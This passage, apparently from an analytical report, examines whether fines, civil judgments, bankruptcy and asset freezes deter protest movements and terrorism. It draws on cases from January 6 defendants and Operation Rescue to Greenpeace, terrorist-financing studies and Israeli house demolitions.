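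The fines seem to have depended on how much of the donated money remained after legal fees. Nathaniel DeGrave had raised more than $120,000, and his lawyer gave the judge documents showing that about $25,000 of it had not gone to lawyers. The judge fined him $25,000. Prosecutors sought a fine of more than $70,000 for Peter Schwartz, who had attacked police with pepper spray and a chair. The judge sent him to prison for more than 14 years but did not fine him. Schwartz's lawyer said the judge saw no basis for a fine if the donations had gone to legal costs.

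A fine equal to the surplus donations takes away what the defendant gained by becoming famous but leaves them no poorer, so it deters only people who would have offended partly for the money. It should discourage donors more, because anything they give beyond the legal bill goes to the government. But supporters can get around it by waiting until after sentencing to give. Chelsea Manning's donors paid off her contempt fines only after her release.

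Trump pardoned almost 1,600 defendants on 20 January 2025. By then judges had ordered more than $1.2 million in fines and restitution, and the government had recovered less than $665,000 of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They ransacked the U.S. Capitol* (2026). Some defendants asked for their money back, and in August 2025 a judge approved a refund of $2,270 to Yvonne St Cyr. By January 2026 at least eight people had applied for refunds. Judges had agreed to refund three, and the other five were appealing against refusals.

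All eight had been appealing their convictions when the pardon came, and courts then threw the convictions out. Judges who granted refunds relied on a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that the state must return money it took because of a conviction that no longer stands. Judges who refused cited an 1877 ruling against a pardoned Confederate sympathiser, which held that only Congress can release money already in the Treasury. Lybrand's *A pardoned Capitol riot defendant wants her restitution money back* describes Felicia Konold, who had never appealed. In 2026 Trump's Justice Department opposed returning her $2,000, while an appeals court was still considering the other claims.

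The pardons therefore ended prison sentences at once but returned very little money. Still, a friendly government can cancel or refund a fine, as the Catalan amnesty also shows, but it cannot give back months already spent in prison. Offenders who think their side may soon be in power thus have some reason to take a fine less seriously. If donors paid the fine, a refund to the defendant could leave that person better off than before the conviction.

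### Penalties that nobody else can pay

Courts can avoid the problem by choosing a penalty that supporters cannot take over. Judge Bunning jailed Kim Davis partly because her supporters planned to pay any fine. According to Spain in English's *Artur Mas and others fined €4.9m* (2018), Spanish courts fined Mas and three of his ministers and also barred them from public office for between one and two years. Donors could not serve the ban for them. Community service works the same way and suits people who have no office to lose. By Lai's reasoning, though, such penalties may win the movement more sympathy than a fine would.

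Ordering offenders to pay from their own income would achieve less, because supporters can pay their rent and leave their wages free for the fine.

Another objection to restricting donations is that giving to a defendant is a form of political expression. William Shipley, a lawyer for more than two dozen January 6 defendants, told the Associated Press that until defendants admit a crime, they are free to claim that they are in jail because of politics. A co-founder of GiveSendGo, the site that hosted most of the appeals, defended legal funds by saying that defendants are presumed innocent and free to hire a lawyer. Both arguments are strong before a conviction, but neither does much to justify raising money to pay the fine afterwards.

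A supporter could still reply that paying the fine is a way of saying the conviction was wrong. The French ban is open to this objection because it restricts public appeals but apparently not private payment. If courts base the fine on donations, supporters can say and give what they like, but a defendant with a popular cause pays more than one whose cause nobody supports. The best defence of this approach is that courts often consider what an offender can afford, and donated money adds to that as much as any other money does.

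That defence works only if judges ignore what the defendant said to raise the money, and prosecutors did not always ignore it themselves. When they asked for a $50,000 fine against John Strand, they complained that he had raised just over $17,300 through false statements about January 6. They also pointed out that he lived in a house bought for more than $3 million. His apparent wealth was a legitimate reason for a large fine, but increasing the fine because of how he described the riot would have punished him for his speech.

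## Can a money judgment shut down a movement's organisation?

Supporters can often raise a few thousand dollars for a fine, and in Catalonia they raised millions of euros. But a court can order an organisation to pay far more than it owns or could raise. That may well close the organisation, but it won't necessarily stop the lawbreaking, because the people involved can carry on under another name.

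Organisations are easier to collect from than individual protesters because they have offices, payrolls and bank accounts. Once a judgment exceeds everything a group owns, a larger judgment takes no more of its current property but does affect future donations. If a group owns 100,000 and owes 2 million, a supporter who gives it 50 is in effect giving the money to its creditor, often the movement's opponent. The supporter would do better to give to a new group with the same aims and no debts. A huge judgment can therefore make a group's name worthless without reducing what people will spend on the cause.

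### How Operation Rescue lost its office

Randall Terry, a used-car salesman from Binghamton, New York, co-founded Operation Rescue in 1987. Its members sat in front of abortion clinics so nobody could get in, and let the police drag them away. At the first big blockade, in New Jersey that November, 350 people from 19 states came at their own expense, and police arrested 200 of them. The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of campaign histories, records 188 blockades in 1988 and 201 in 1989.

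Christianity Today's *Showdown in Atlanta* (1988) reports that protesters arrested there could at first leave custody by signing a form, but the authorities later began to require bond. Some activists responded by pledging to spend 100 days in jail. Police arrested Terry over the Atlanta protests in July 1989, and his spokesman said there were no plans to post the $50,000 bond, according to the Los Angeles Times.

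Later that year Terry chose jail over a fine, usually reported as $1,000. He served four months before an anonymous donor paid. Christianity Today's *Operation Rescue HQ Closed* puts the payment at $550 and quotes Terry as saying it was "a distress" to him that officials still got the money. He objected to where the money went, whereas someone who valued the penalty as a signal, in Lai's sense, might have objected to leaving jail early.

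Operation Rescue was meanwhile losing a separate lawsuit brought by the National Organization for Women (NOW). It refused to pay a $50,000 contempt fine that arose from the case, and in December 1989 federal prosecutors seized its bank accounts. It closed its headquarters early in 1990, with debts of $70,000. So a fairly small sum was enough to close the national office of a movement whose blockades had led to thousands of arrests.

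Terry said the movement "will not even skip a beat", because more than 100 local groups would carry on. That claim can be checked against the figures below, which come mainly from *2021 Violence & Disruption Statistics* by the National Abortion Federation, the professional association of abortion providers. The report counts 1,064 blockades up to 2021. Ms. Magazine's *‘Barrage of Harassment, Intimidation and Violent Attacks’ on Abortion Clinics* (2025) gives 1,071 up to 2024, which implies about seven in the three years after 2021.

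| Period | Blockades | Arrests at blockades |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–89 | 385 | 24,380 |
| 1990 | 34 | 1,363 |
| 1991 | 41 | 3,885 |
| 1992 | 83 | 2,580 |
| 1993 | 66 | 1,236 |
| 1994 (new federal law from May) | 25 | 217 |
| 1995 | 5 | 54 |
| 1996 | 7 | 65 |
| 1997 | 25 | 29 |
| 1998–99 | 3 | 18 |
| 2000–09 | 87 | 4 |
| 2010–14 | 38 | 5 |
| 2015–16 | 96 | 1 |
| 2017 | 104 | 10 |
| 2018–19 | 52 | 2 |
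| 2020–21 | 13 | 45 |
| 2022–24 | about 7 | about 20 |
| 2025 | 6 | not known |

Blockades fell from 201 in 1989 to 34 in 1990, the year the office closed. These figures come from different counts, but the counts agree closely, since the database's total for 1988 and 1989 is 389.

The decline had started before the seizure. *Is Operation Rescue Over?*, an article in a left-wing magazine, dates it from the summer of 1989 and mainly credits counter-protesters who had learned to outmanoeuvre the blockades. On Mother's Day that year, 1,500 people attended an Operation Rescue rally in Chicago and police arrested nearly 200. A later Mother's Day protest there drew 100 people and led to 26 arrests. The article adds that local court cases and fines were straining the chapters. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, judgments drove some chapters into bankruptcy.

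Blockades then recovered without the Binghamton office. Arrests nearly tripled in 1991, largely because of a summer campaign in Wichita, Kansas, and the number of blockades doubled in 1992. Losing its accounts may have hurt the movement for a year or two, but the effect was bound to be weak because participants had always paid for their own travel and a sit-in needs little else.

### Fines, prison, police and murder

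In May 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act. A first offence of non-violent obstruction now carried up to six months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Clinics, state attorneys general and the federal government could also sue for damages. Between 1993 and 1995, clinic blockades fell by 92 per cent and arrests at them by 96 per cent.

This is the largest drop in lawbreaking after a new penalty in any of the protest cases so far, but it is hard to say how much of it the fine caused. Arrests had already fallen by a third in 1992 and by half in 1993. The second fall came even though the Supreme Court had weakened the law in one respect that January, when it ruled that clinics could not use an old civil rights law against blockades. An anti-abortion extremist also murdered a doctor, David Gunn, in Florida in March 1993, which embarrassed many peaceful opponents of abortion.

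GAO's *Abortion Clinics* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, surveyed 42 clinics. Twenty-seven had blockades in the two years before the Act, and six had them in the two years to March 1998. Thirty-five said the Act had deterred or reduced incidents. The comparison probably exaggerates the Act's effect, because abortion rights groups had picked these clinics for their high levels of trouble before the Act, and some would have had less trouble later even without it.

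Many of the clinics also credited other causes. Eleven mentioned other legal action, such as local injunctions, ten mentioned public revulsion at violence, and seven mentioned the local police. Three of the four police departments that saw no effect from the Act explained that serious incidents in their area had already stopped.

The best testimony for deterrence in the GAO report comes from a representative of an anti-abortion group, who said the Act had "raised the pricetag for participation" and reduced his group's activities because many committed people would not risk federal charges. However, federal charges threaten prison and a criminal record as well as a fine. Officials at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms thought the Act worked because it hit offenders "in the pocketbook", but they offered no way to separate the effect of financial penalties from that of prison and a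 criminal record.

Prison had already become a greater risk before the Act. Christianity Today's *Time to Face the Consequences* describes protesters who were jailed for 30 days or more for trespassing, an offence that would normally bring a small fine. Police also used more painful methods of arrest. Courts took longer to settle fines. In 1994 an appeals court upheld a finding that Terry, Operation Rescue and others had broken an injunction, but told the trial judge to reconsider the fines. He was still dealing with them two years later (Oberdorfer, 1996, *NOW v. Operation Rescue*).

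One federal prosecutor's office told GAO that it had charged 12 people over three blockades. It said the charges took them off the streets and seemed to deter others, leaving a core group who would be hard to deter. If the office was right, the occasional participants dropped out, much as in the earlier example of how a heavier fine can shrink a movement while making its average member more committed.

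The people who stayed in the movement did not generally switch from blockades to arson after the Act. The National Abortion Federation recorded 42 cases of arson in 1992–94 and 25 in 1995–97. Three clinics and one anti-abortion group thought that the Act had made violence worse by driving peaceful protesters away. All four murders of 1994 came after Congress passed it, which fits that idea, but the first murder came before, and there were none from 1995 to 1997. These numbers are too small to rule out that the Act pushed a few individuals towards violence.

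Recorded picketing, which is lawful, rose from 1,356 incidents in 1995 to 8,402 in 1998. Some blockaders may have switched to picketing. But the clinics in the GAO survey mostly described smaller and calmer pickets, so part of the increase may have come from better record-keeping.

### When enforcement weakened

The maximum penalties did not change in the 2010s, yet recorded blockades rose to 104 in 2017. The National Abortion Federation's *2017 Violence and Disruption Statistics* says the political climate had emboldened extremists, but also that more of the federation's members were reporting and that the count had expanded to Latin America in 2013. Blockades led to about 19 arrests each in 1993 and one arrest for every ten blockades in 2017, so the later blockades were much smaller or police treated them more gently. In 2017 federal prosecutors charged ten people after Operation Save America,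 a successor to Operation Rescue, blocked a clinic entrance.

In January 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 anti-abortion activists convicted under the Act, and his administration cut back on enforcing it. Blockades rose from one in 2024 to six in 2025. The National Abortion Federation's *Abortion Clinics Saw Rise in Assault, Stalking, Threats of Violence in 2025* suggests that extremists may be testing the limits of weaker enforcement. An increase of five blockades could also be due to chance.

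If fear of federal prison had been the only thing holding people back, the increase would probably have been much larger. Some threat remained, because a later government could prosecute and clinics could still sue for damages. But the movement of 1989 was gone, and the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Many states then banned abortion, which closed clinics and gave activists less reason to block the remaining ones.

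### Did state laws deter or provoke?

Several states passed their own laws to protect abortion clinics in the early 1990s. Those states should have had fewer crimes against abortion providers if penalties deter, and more if penalties provoke radicals. In *The Impact of State Laws Protecting Abortion Clinics and Reproductive Rights*, Pridemore and Freilich (2007) compared the strength of state laws with clinics' experience of several kinds of crime, allowing for other differences. They found no effect in either direction.

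That result counts against any large effect, but the test could have missed a small one. States with the most trouble had the most reason to pass a law, so the law might have reduced crime there only to the level found elsewhere. Federal law has also covered every state since 1994, so a state law had less to add. The laws also carried penalties other than fines, so the test does not isolate the effect of financial penalties.

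A later analysis of incidents from 1975 to 2008 did find a backlash. Harassment and vandalism increased in states that had banned minor forms of anti-abortion crime, while other kinds of state law had no effect. Following states over time is a better method than comparing them once, but a new law may also lead clinics to report incidents they used to ignore, and minor offences are the most likely to have gone unreported.

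### Debts that follow people home

Closing an organisation does not free its leaders from judgments against them personally. In Buffalo, New York, courts had imposed $200,000 in fines and legal fees on six activists and a local group since 1992. Warner (1999), in *Opponent of Abortion, Wife File for Bankruptcy*, reports that most of it was still unpaid. Sympathetic doctors paid one clergyman's $20,000 fine, and a clinic took part of the wages he earned from a church until he left town.

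Bonnie Behn received a $10,000 contempt fine for harassing a patient and then a bill for $25,260 in legal fees. She and her husband had only $11,200 in assets. She owed the money to the clinic she had protested against, and asked how she could "ever give a penny" to people who, in her view, killed children. She saw paying the clinic as a betrayal of her cause, though she might not have seen a fine owed to the state that way. Courts could avoid this problem by sending the money elsewhere, but then the clinic would get no compensation.

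The debt did not keep her household out of the movement. The Behns filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, which they blamed on her husband's poor health. He was then organising a week of protests for the following month. The clinic's lawyer, Glenn Murray, argued that such debts still deter people, because debtors must either own nothing or risk losing what they own. That risk matters to someone who hopes to buy a house, but the Behns, a retired couple with an old Buick, had less to lose.

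Terry had filed for bankruptcy in November 1998, owing $1.6 million to NOW and Planned Parenthood. Bankruptcy can cancel a debt that a person has no hope of paying. For someone with 10,000 in savings who could spare 3,000 a year for 20 years, the court can take only the 10,000 if bankruptcy cancels the debt, but can eventually collect up to 70,000 if the debt survives. A penalty larger than the person's savings may therefore still deter them if bankruptcy can't cancel it. But a debt of $1.6 million will probably never be paid off, so someone who already owes that much has little more to lose from another fine.

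Senator Charles Schumer of New York attached a rider to a bankruptcy bill to stop people from using bankruptcy to cancel penalties for abortion protests. Supporters thought bankruptcy should help the unlucky, not people who had deliberately broken a court order. Opponents said the rider singled out one cause and that the law already prevented people from cancelling debts for deliberate wrongdoing. In December 1999, a judge ruled under existing law that Behn could not use bankruptcy to escape her debt (Beebe, 1999, *Abortion Foe Is Barred from Escaping Fines via Bankruptcy*), which lends some support to the second objection. The bill failed in 2002, partly because House members opposed to abortion refused to accept the rider. Congress passed a bankruptcy law without it in 2005.

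Another group of activists avoided paying by winning on appeal. The Guttmacher Institute explains that in 1994 the Supreme Court let clinics sue protesters under a law written to target the Mafia, even though the protesters had no economic motive. In 1998 a jury awarded two clinics nearly $86,000, which the law allowed the judge to triple. *Anti-Abortion Extremists Refuse to Pay Damages* (Feminist Majority Foundation, 1998) reports that Joseph Scheidler, one of the defendants, said that whatever the amount, "they won't get it". The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2003.

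### Suits against racist groups

Lawyers for victims of racist violence have used large judgments with the open aim of closing the groups responsible. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, brought the first two cases below.

| Defendants | Awarded | Collected | What members did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Klans of America, 1987 | $7 million | A headquarters building that sold for about $52,000, and some wages | The group collapsed; other Klan groups continued |
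| Aryan Nations, 2000 | $6.3 million | A compound that sold for $250,000 | The leader carried on from a nearby house; the group later split |
| Organisers of the 2017 Charlottesville rally, 2021 | About $26 million, later cut | Apparently little | Some groups had already dissolved, split or changed their names |

Members of the United Klans killed Michael Donald, a Black 19-year-old, in Mobile, Alabama, in 1981. His mother sued, and her lawyers persuaded a jury that the organisation shared the blame. She received the group's building, which was worth less than 1 per cent of the damages awarded but was its only substantial property. The judgment ended an organisation that was already weak. The United Klans had been shrinking since the 1960s, and one of the killers was on death row while the other was serving a life sentence.

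The case against Aryan Nations, a neo-Nazi group, began in 1998, when guards at its compound in Idaho chased a passing car, shot at it and assaulted the mother and son inside. The group's founder, Richard Butler, went bankrupt after the verdict. The victims took the compound and sold it to a foundation, which had the buildings demolished. A supporter gave Butler a place to live, and he kept leading marches until he died in 2004. Rival factions then fought over the group's name.

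Losing the compound mattered more to Aryan Nations than losing an office had mattered to Operation Rescue. Racists from across the country had gathered at the compound every year, and the group could not easily find another place to burn crosses and train in private. But Butler was also in his eighties and had no obvious successor.

In August 2017, a man at a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, drove into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. Nine people who were injured or otherwise harmed sued the organisers in *Sines v. Kessler*. The jury awarded $24 million in punitive damages, but the judge reduced this to $350,000 because state law limits such damages. In 2024 an appeals court applied the limit to each plaintiff separately, which raised the total to $2.8 million. The defendants also owed compensation and several million dollars in legal fees, which most of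 them were unlikely to be able to pay.

Much of the damage to the organisers came before the verdict. Richard Spencer, the best known of them, complained in 2020 that the case was financially crippling him. But members of one defendant group, Vanguard America, had left to form Patriot Front within weeks of the rally, before anyone had sued. Patriot Front became one of the most active white supremacist groups in the country. The plaintiffs could collect only from the people and groups they had named, not from a new group with different leaders.

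These three suits closed or weakened particular groups, even though the plaintiffs in two of them collected almost none of the award. The suits are not good evidence that racist violence fell, because showing that would require counting attacks by former members, including those who joined other groups or acted alone.

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The largest judgment against a protest organisation concerns the Dakota Access Pipeline, an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe led protests against its construction in 2016 and 2017, with support from Greenpeace and many other groups. In March 2025 a jury in Morton County, North Dakota, ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay the pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, about $667 million. The jury found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts against the company and had published false statements that damaged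 its reputation.

Judge James Gion cut the award to $345 million that October and made it final in February 2026. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 he refused a new trial. Greenpeace will now appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Energy Transfer had also planned to ask that court to restore some of the damages Gion removed, according to KVRR's *Pipeline developer goes to ND Supreme Court*.

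Energy Transfer argues that Greenpeace is simply paying for the harm it caused. On this view, a good cause does not entitle anyone to incite trespass or spread falsehoods, and a business that loses money as a result should be able to recover it. A unanimous jury agreed after more than three weeks of evidence from dozens of witnesses, including Indigenous activists and Greenpeace staff.

Greenpeace calls Energy Transfer's lawsuit a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation), meaning one brought to silence critics. Energy Transfer denies this. Groups that help at a protest cannot control everyone who turns up. If they might owe hundreds of millions of dollars for what other people do, they may stop offering even lawful help, such as training in non-violence. They can more easily avoid making false statements, but a small group may still keep quiet about a true claim if it could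 not afford to defend it in court.

Greenpeace also says the trial was unfair. Many people in Morton County had bad memories of the protests, the local economy depends on energy, and residents had received mailings critical of the protesters before the trial. Gion replied that every juror had sworn to be impartial. He added that a second trial in Fargo could delay other cases for years. That is a reason to avoid a second trial, but it doesn't show that the first was fair. He left the alleged legal errors to the appeal.

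A committee of lawyers who watched all 18 days of the trial sided with Greenpeace and called the damages "wildly exorbitant", according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee included Steven Donziger, who once won a $9.5 billion judgment against the oil company Chevron, so it was hardly neutral. The appeal should be a better guide to whether the criticism was justified.

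Both sides could be partly right. Greenpeace might deserve to pay for some of what it did, and the sum might still be large enough to frighten groups that have done nothing wrong. On Cooter's distinction, compensation should match the company's loss, but the judgment also includes exemplary damages, which exist to punish and deter. The case for exemplary damages is weaker if they mostly deter lawful advocacy.

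Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under European rules against SLAPPs. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court sided with the company by 4 votes to 1 (960 The Patriot, *North Dakota Supreme Court sides with Energy Transfer in Greenpeace fight*). In August Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim that the American case had no legal basis and barred it from seeking money that would offset the verdict. The Dutch case had moved forward in June (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*), so the two legal systems may yet reach conflicting decisions.

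So far the judgment has not silenced Greenpeace, which published criticism of Energy Transfer's environmental record in December 2025 and was planning a climate case against the meat company JBS in May 2026. In *Energy Transfer’s SLAPP*, an article for Greenpeace International, Bigda claims that the company's retaliation has even strengthened resistance. It is too early to judge, because the appeal is still to come and the effect on Greenpeace's budget has mostly been legal bills. If the judgment stands, it could bankrupt the American organisations while Greenpeace's branches in other countries carry on, much as the local rescue groups outlived the office in Binghamton.

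Any effect on other groups will be harder to observe, since an organisation that decides not to help at the next pipeline protest has no reason to announce it. Researchers could ask groups that supported the Standing Rock protests whether they still send trainers and supplies to similar camps, and whether their insurers still cover this work. They would need to ask about lawful help separately from sabotage, because Energy Transfer says it wants to deter sabotage, while Greenpeace fears a chilling effect on lawful help such as training and food deliveries.

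## Do asset freezes, forfeiture and house demolitions stop terrorist attacks?

Governments go after terrorists' money mainly to incapacitate armed groups, hoping that they will run short of explosives, vehicles and safe houses. They rely less on deterrence because losing money matters little to people who expect to die in the attack, as some members do, or who are ready to spend life in prison. A money judgment can close an organisation that has an office and a payroll, but it is harder to enforce against armed groups because they hide their property.

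The same measures can deter people less directly involved in an attack. A shopkeeper who sends money to an armed group abroad, or a bank that handles the transfer, usually has a lot to lose and does not want to sacrifice it for the cause. Israel has also tried to deter attackers by demolishing their families' homes, on the theory that people willing to die may still care what happens to their parents.

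### From a name on a list to a blocked account

A freeze usually begins with designation, when a government or an international body puts a person or group on a public list. The United Nations Security Council keeps the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, under a series of resolutions starting with Resolution 1267 in 1999. Resolution 1373 of 2001 requires states to freeze the assets of other terrorists too, so governments and regional bodies also keep their own lists. Banks must then block the accounts of anyone listed, and people who give money to a listed person or group can be prosecuted. A freeze is fast because the government doesn't need a conviction first, as Canada showed when it used one against the convoy protesters.

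Forfeiture takes the money permanently and usually requires a court to find that the money belonged to terrorists or was meant for terrorism. This takes longer and requires more evidence than a freeze, so governments often freeze the money first and seek forfeiture later.

Asset freezes and prosecutions for terrorist financing both have gaps. *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025), a report by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating terrorist financing, notes that countries can decide whether to adopt one another's sanctions lists. A group whose accounts are frozen in one country may therefore still be able to bank in another. In the latest round of assessments, 69 per cent of jurisdictions had major or structural weaknesses in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism, which weakens the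 threat of punishment for potential funders.

### What an attack costs

Even very deadly attacks have been cheap. Most of the estimates below come from a 2004 United Nations report cited in *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (Limodio, 2022). The London figure comes from *Le financement du terrorisme* (IEMed, 2018).

| Attack | Estimated direct cost |
|---|---|
| US embassies in East Africa, 1998 | $50,000 or less |
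| USS Cole, Aden, 2000 | $10,000 or less |
| Bali, 2002 | $50,000 or less |
| Marriott Hotel, Jakarta, 2003 | About $30,000 |
| Istanbul, 2003 | Less than $40,000 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | About $10,000 |
| London transport, 2005 | About $14,000 |

One person with a job could save or borrow some of these sums. A government that freezes a million dollars but misses an account holding $10,000 may not prevent an attack on the scale of Madrid. The Madrid bombers also traded drugs for explosives that petty criminals had stolen from a mine, which no bank could have blocked.

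However, these estimates leave out training camps, salaries, propaganda and support for members' families. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) cites a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks of September 2001, and notes that some writers think attacks account for only a tenth of an organisation's budget. Some groups have run short of money. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 couldn't afford a more powerful bomb, and documents from a hideout in the Philippines showed that Jemaah Islamiyah had dropped plans for larger attacks in Manila because it lacked the money.

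A shortage of money doesn't always reduce attacks straight away. Suppose a group has a budget of 500,000 a year and spends 50,000 of it on five bombings. If a freeze takes 100,000, the group can still carry out all five by spending less on training and salaries. The freeze may only reduce attacks a year or two later, when the group has fewer trained members.

### How small cells pay

Oftedal studied 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, using court documents and press reports. Three-quarters of the plots probably cost less than $10,000. Fifty-eight per cent of the cells used their members' own wages, benefits or savings, and 28 per cent used theft or robbery. About a quarter had help from an international organisation such as al-Qaeda, and only two used money from Islamic charities, which governments had watched closely. When cells received outside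 money, supporters mostly handed it over in cash at a meeting.

Nineteen of the 40 cells paid for everything themselves. None did so between 1994 and 2001, but 44 per cent did in 2002–07 and 61 per cent in 2008–13. Oftedal suggests that tighter financial controls after 2001 may have cut off support from abroad, but acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Al-Qaeda also lost its bases in Afghanistan in those years, which would have reduced its support for distant cells even without asset freezes.

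Fifty-three per cent of the self-financed cells carried out their attacks, compared with 21 per cent of the cells with outside help (about ten cells and four, respectively). The self-financed cells tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, and they received no money from known terrorists that could have alerted the police. If freezes pushed European jihadists towards self-financing, they may have prevented some ambitious plots but led to more small ones that are harder to detect. However, the sample would miss many of the plots that freezes stopped, because it leaves out anyone who gave up for lack of money before the police or the press noticed them.

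A decade later, FATF describes lone attackers and small cells that live on wages, benefits, small loans and petty crime, and increasingly use knives or vehicles instead of guns. People who funded themselves carried out the vast majority of racially or ethnically motivated attacks in recent history, sometimes using tools they already owned. A freeze requires authorities to name a person in advance, but these attackers' spending looks like everyone else's, so investigators mostly find the useful financial evidence after the attack.

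Financial records can still help the police find people. Oftedal notes that an American programme for tracking international bank transfers helped prevent or investigate several European plots, including the 2006 plan to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Watching an account may be more useful to the police than freezing it.

Large groups can avoid banks too, for example by having gunmen collect taxes at roadblocks. Bauer and Levitt (2022), in *Funding in Place*, describe organisations that live off the people and resources of areas that governments barely control.

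### Silver prices and bombings in Pakistan

The effect of a freeze is hard to measure by counting attacks before and after it, because governments freeze a group's assets when they are worried about the group, and tend to raid its safe houses at the same time. Limodio avoided this problem by studying a change in terrorists' income that no government had intended.

At the start of Ramadan, Pakistan's government collects zakat, the charitable giving that Islam requires, by taking 2.5 per cent of the balance of bank accounts above a threshold. Only Sunni Muslims have to pay. The threshold is the price of about 612 grams of silver, and officials announce it two days beforehand. When silver is expensive, the threshold is higher, so more people are exempt and give more to charity themselves. Some of that money reaches armed groups, because several have had charitable branches. A founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba,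 one of the largest, headed a charitable foundation until 2018.

When silver rose from $9 to about $16 an ounce, the average yearly donation in Sunni areas rose by only about 8 per cent, from 9,500 rupees (roughly $55) to 10,240. The increase was largest among people on middle incomes, which makes sense because the rich are above the threshold whatever silver costs, and many of the poor have no bank account.

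Limodio then followed 1,750 cities from 1970 to 2018, a period with more than 14,000 attacks. When silver was expensive, Sunni-majority cities had more attacks, but only in the month when Ramadan began and the month after. Bombings and heavily armed assaults increased, while attacks that need less equipment, such as stabbings and kidnappings, did not. The effect was three to six times as large where many charities dealt in cash.

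Most of the additional attacks came from Sunni groups, although other groups were active in the same cities. Weaker policing during Ramadan would have helped all of them, so it is unlikely to explain the increase. Limodio also found no detectable effect around Eid al-Adha, a holiday when people give to charity regardless of silver prices.

Another version of the abstract for *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks* gives the elasticity of attacks to financing as 0.25, so 10 per cent more money means about 2.5 per cent more attacks. If groups had no other income and spent all of this money on attacks, attacks would also rise by 10 per cent. The smaller increase suggests that groups had other sources of money or spent much of the extra on other things. At the same elasticity, halving a group's funds would reduce its attacks by about 16 per cent, but this is a guess because donations in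 the study never changed by anything close to half.

A change in the price of silver doesn't threaten anyone with punishment, so this is unusually clean evidence of a budget effect. Limodio also used software to find recruitment messages among more than four million posts on jihadist-friendly forums. Extra money did not immediately lead to more recruitment, but it led to more attacks where recruitment was already high. The groups seem to have had enough willing people but too little money to equip them.

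A freeze should therefore work better against car bombings than against knife attacks. *Choking local funding prevents terrorism* (2022), an article about the study, concludes that financial measures can be effective to the extent that they limit access to funds. That condition matters because groups can evade a freeze, and Limodio measured the effect of donations, not freezes. The effect also depends on groups struggling to store money or move it between cities. A group with a rich central treasury could replace what a local branch loses. Limodio also warns that the results are specific to Pakistan.

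### Demolishing the family home

Once a suicide bomber has died, the state can punish only the people the bomber cared about, for example by demolishing the family's home. In Becker's terms, the chance of this penalty is high because the army can usually identify the bomber and find the house. Its severity depends on how much the bomber minds the family losing their home and on whether anyone will pay to rebuild it.

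In punitive demolitions, the Israeli army destroys or seals the homes of people it links to an attack, including those who planned or assisted it. Its power to do this comes from a 1945 British regulation headed "Forfeiture and Demolition of property", which lets a military commander confiscate a house and then destroy it. The army demolished about 1,400 houses in the late 1960s and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992. It stopped in 1998 and resumed in October 2001, a year into the second Palestinian uprising, or intifada.

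*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) combined Israeli security records of every Palestinian suicide attacker with data on house demolitions from the human rights group B'Tselem.

| Year | Suicide attackers | Punitive demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 (October to December) | 3 | 0 |
| 2001 | 32 | 6 |
| 2002 | 59 | 235 |
| 2003 | 28 | 218 |
| 2004 | 15 | 167 |
| 2005 | 13 | 2 |

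Either side could cite these totals. The number of attackers fell after demolitions became common, but it stayed low in 2005, when demolitions had almost stopped. The army also demolished the most houses in the districts that sent the most attackers, so a simple comparison between districts makes demolitions look as if they cause attacks.

### The case that demolitions work

Benmelech and colleagues dealt with this by asking whether a district produced fewer attackers than usual in the month after it had more demolitions than usual. They had 16 districts and 63 months, or 1,008 observations, and used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events:

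expected attackers = exp(βH + controls + district effect + year effect)

H is the number of punitive demolitions in the district in the previous month, and β measures how they change the expected number of attackers. The district effect accounts for districts that are always more violent, and the year effect for years that are more violent everywhere. The controls include unemployment, schooling and, in some versions, curfews and Palestinian deaths.

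Each extra demolition reduced the number of attackers from that district in the next month by an estimated 6 per cent (β = −0.061). An increase of one standard deviation, or about two demolitions, reduced the number by 11.7 per cent. The effect faded after a month and did not spread to neighbouring districts.

This reduction is small in absolute terms. The average district produced 0.15 attackers a month, so a 6 per cent reduction means one fewer attacker for every 110 or so demolitions. In Nablus, which produced the most attackers, there would be one fewer for about every 25. The demolished houses had six or seven residents each, so 25 demolitions would make roughly 160 people homeless.

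The researchers argue that the demolitions reduced attacks through deterrence rather than incapacitation. If the army was arresting members of a cell while destroying their houses, the arrests might have caused the drop. To check this, the researchers excluded cases in which a demolition followed an attack from the same place within a month, when the army was most likely to be taking other measures too, and found nearly the same result. This supports their argument, but the check excluded only 20 observations, and soldiers may also have made arrests around the remaining demolitions.

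The effect also fades surprisingly quickly for deterrence, since once the policy was in force, every potential attacker could expect to lose the family home, whether or not the army had recently demolished a house nearby. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that walking past a ruined house may leave people feeling humiliated and passive, which would reduce attacks without anyone weighing the risk to their own home.

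### Did other demolitions backfire?

The army also demolished houses because of where they stood, for example to clear the border between Gaza and Egypt, without accusing the residents of anything. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions precautionary and have data on 1,172 of them from 2004 and 2005, nearly all in Gaza. An increase of one standard deviation in a district's precautionary demolitions, or about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 per cent more suicide attackers from that district in the following month. They conclude that selective punishment reduces attacks, while indiscriminate harm leads to more of them.

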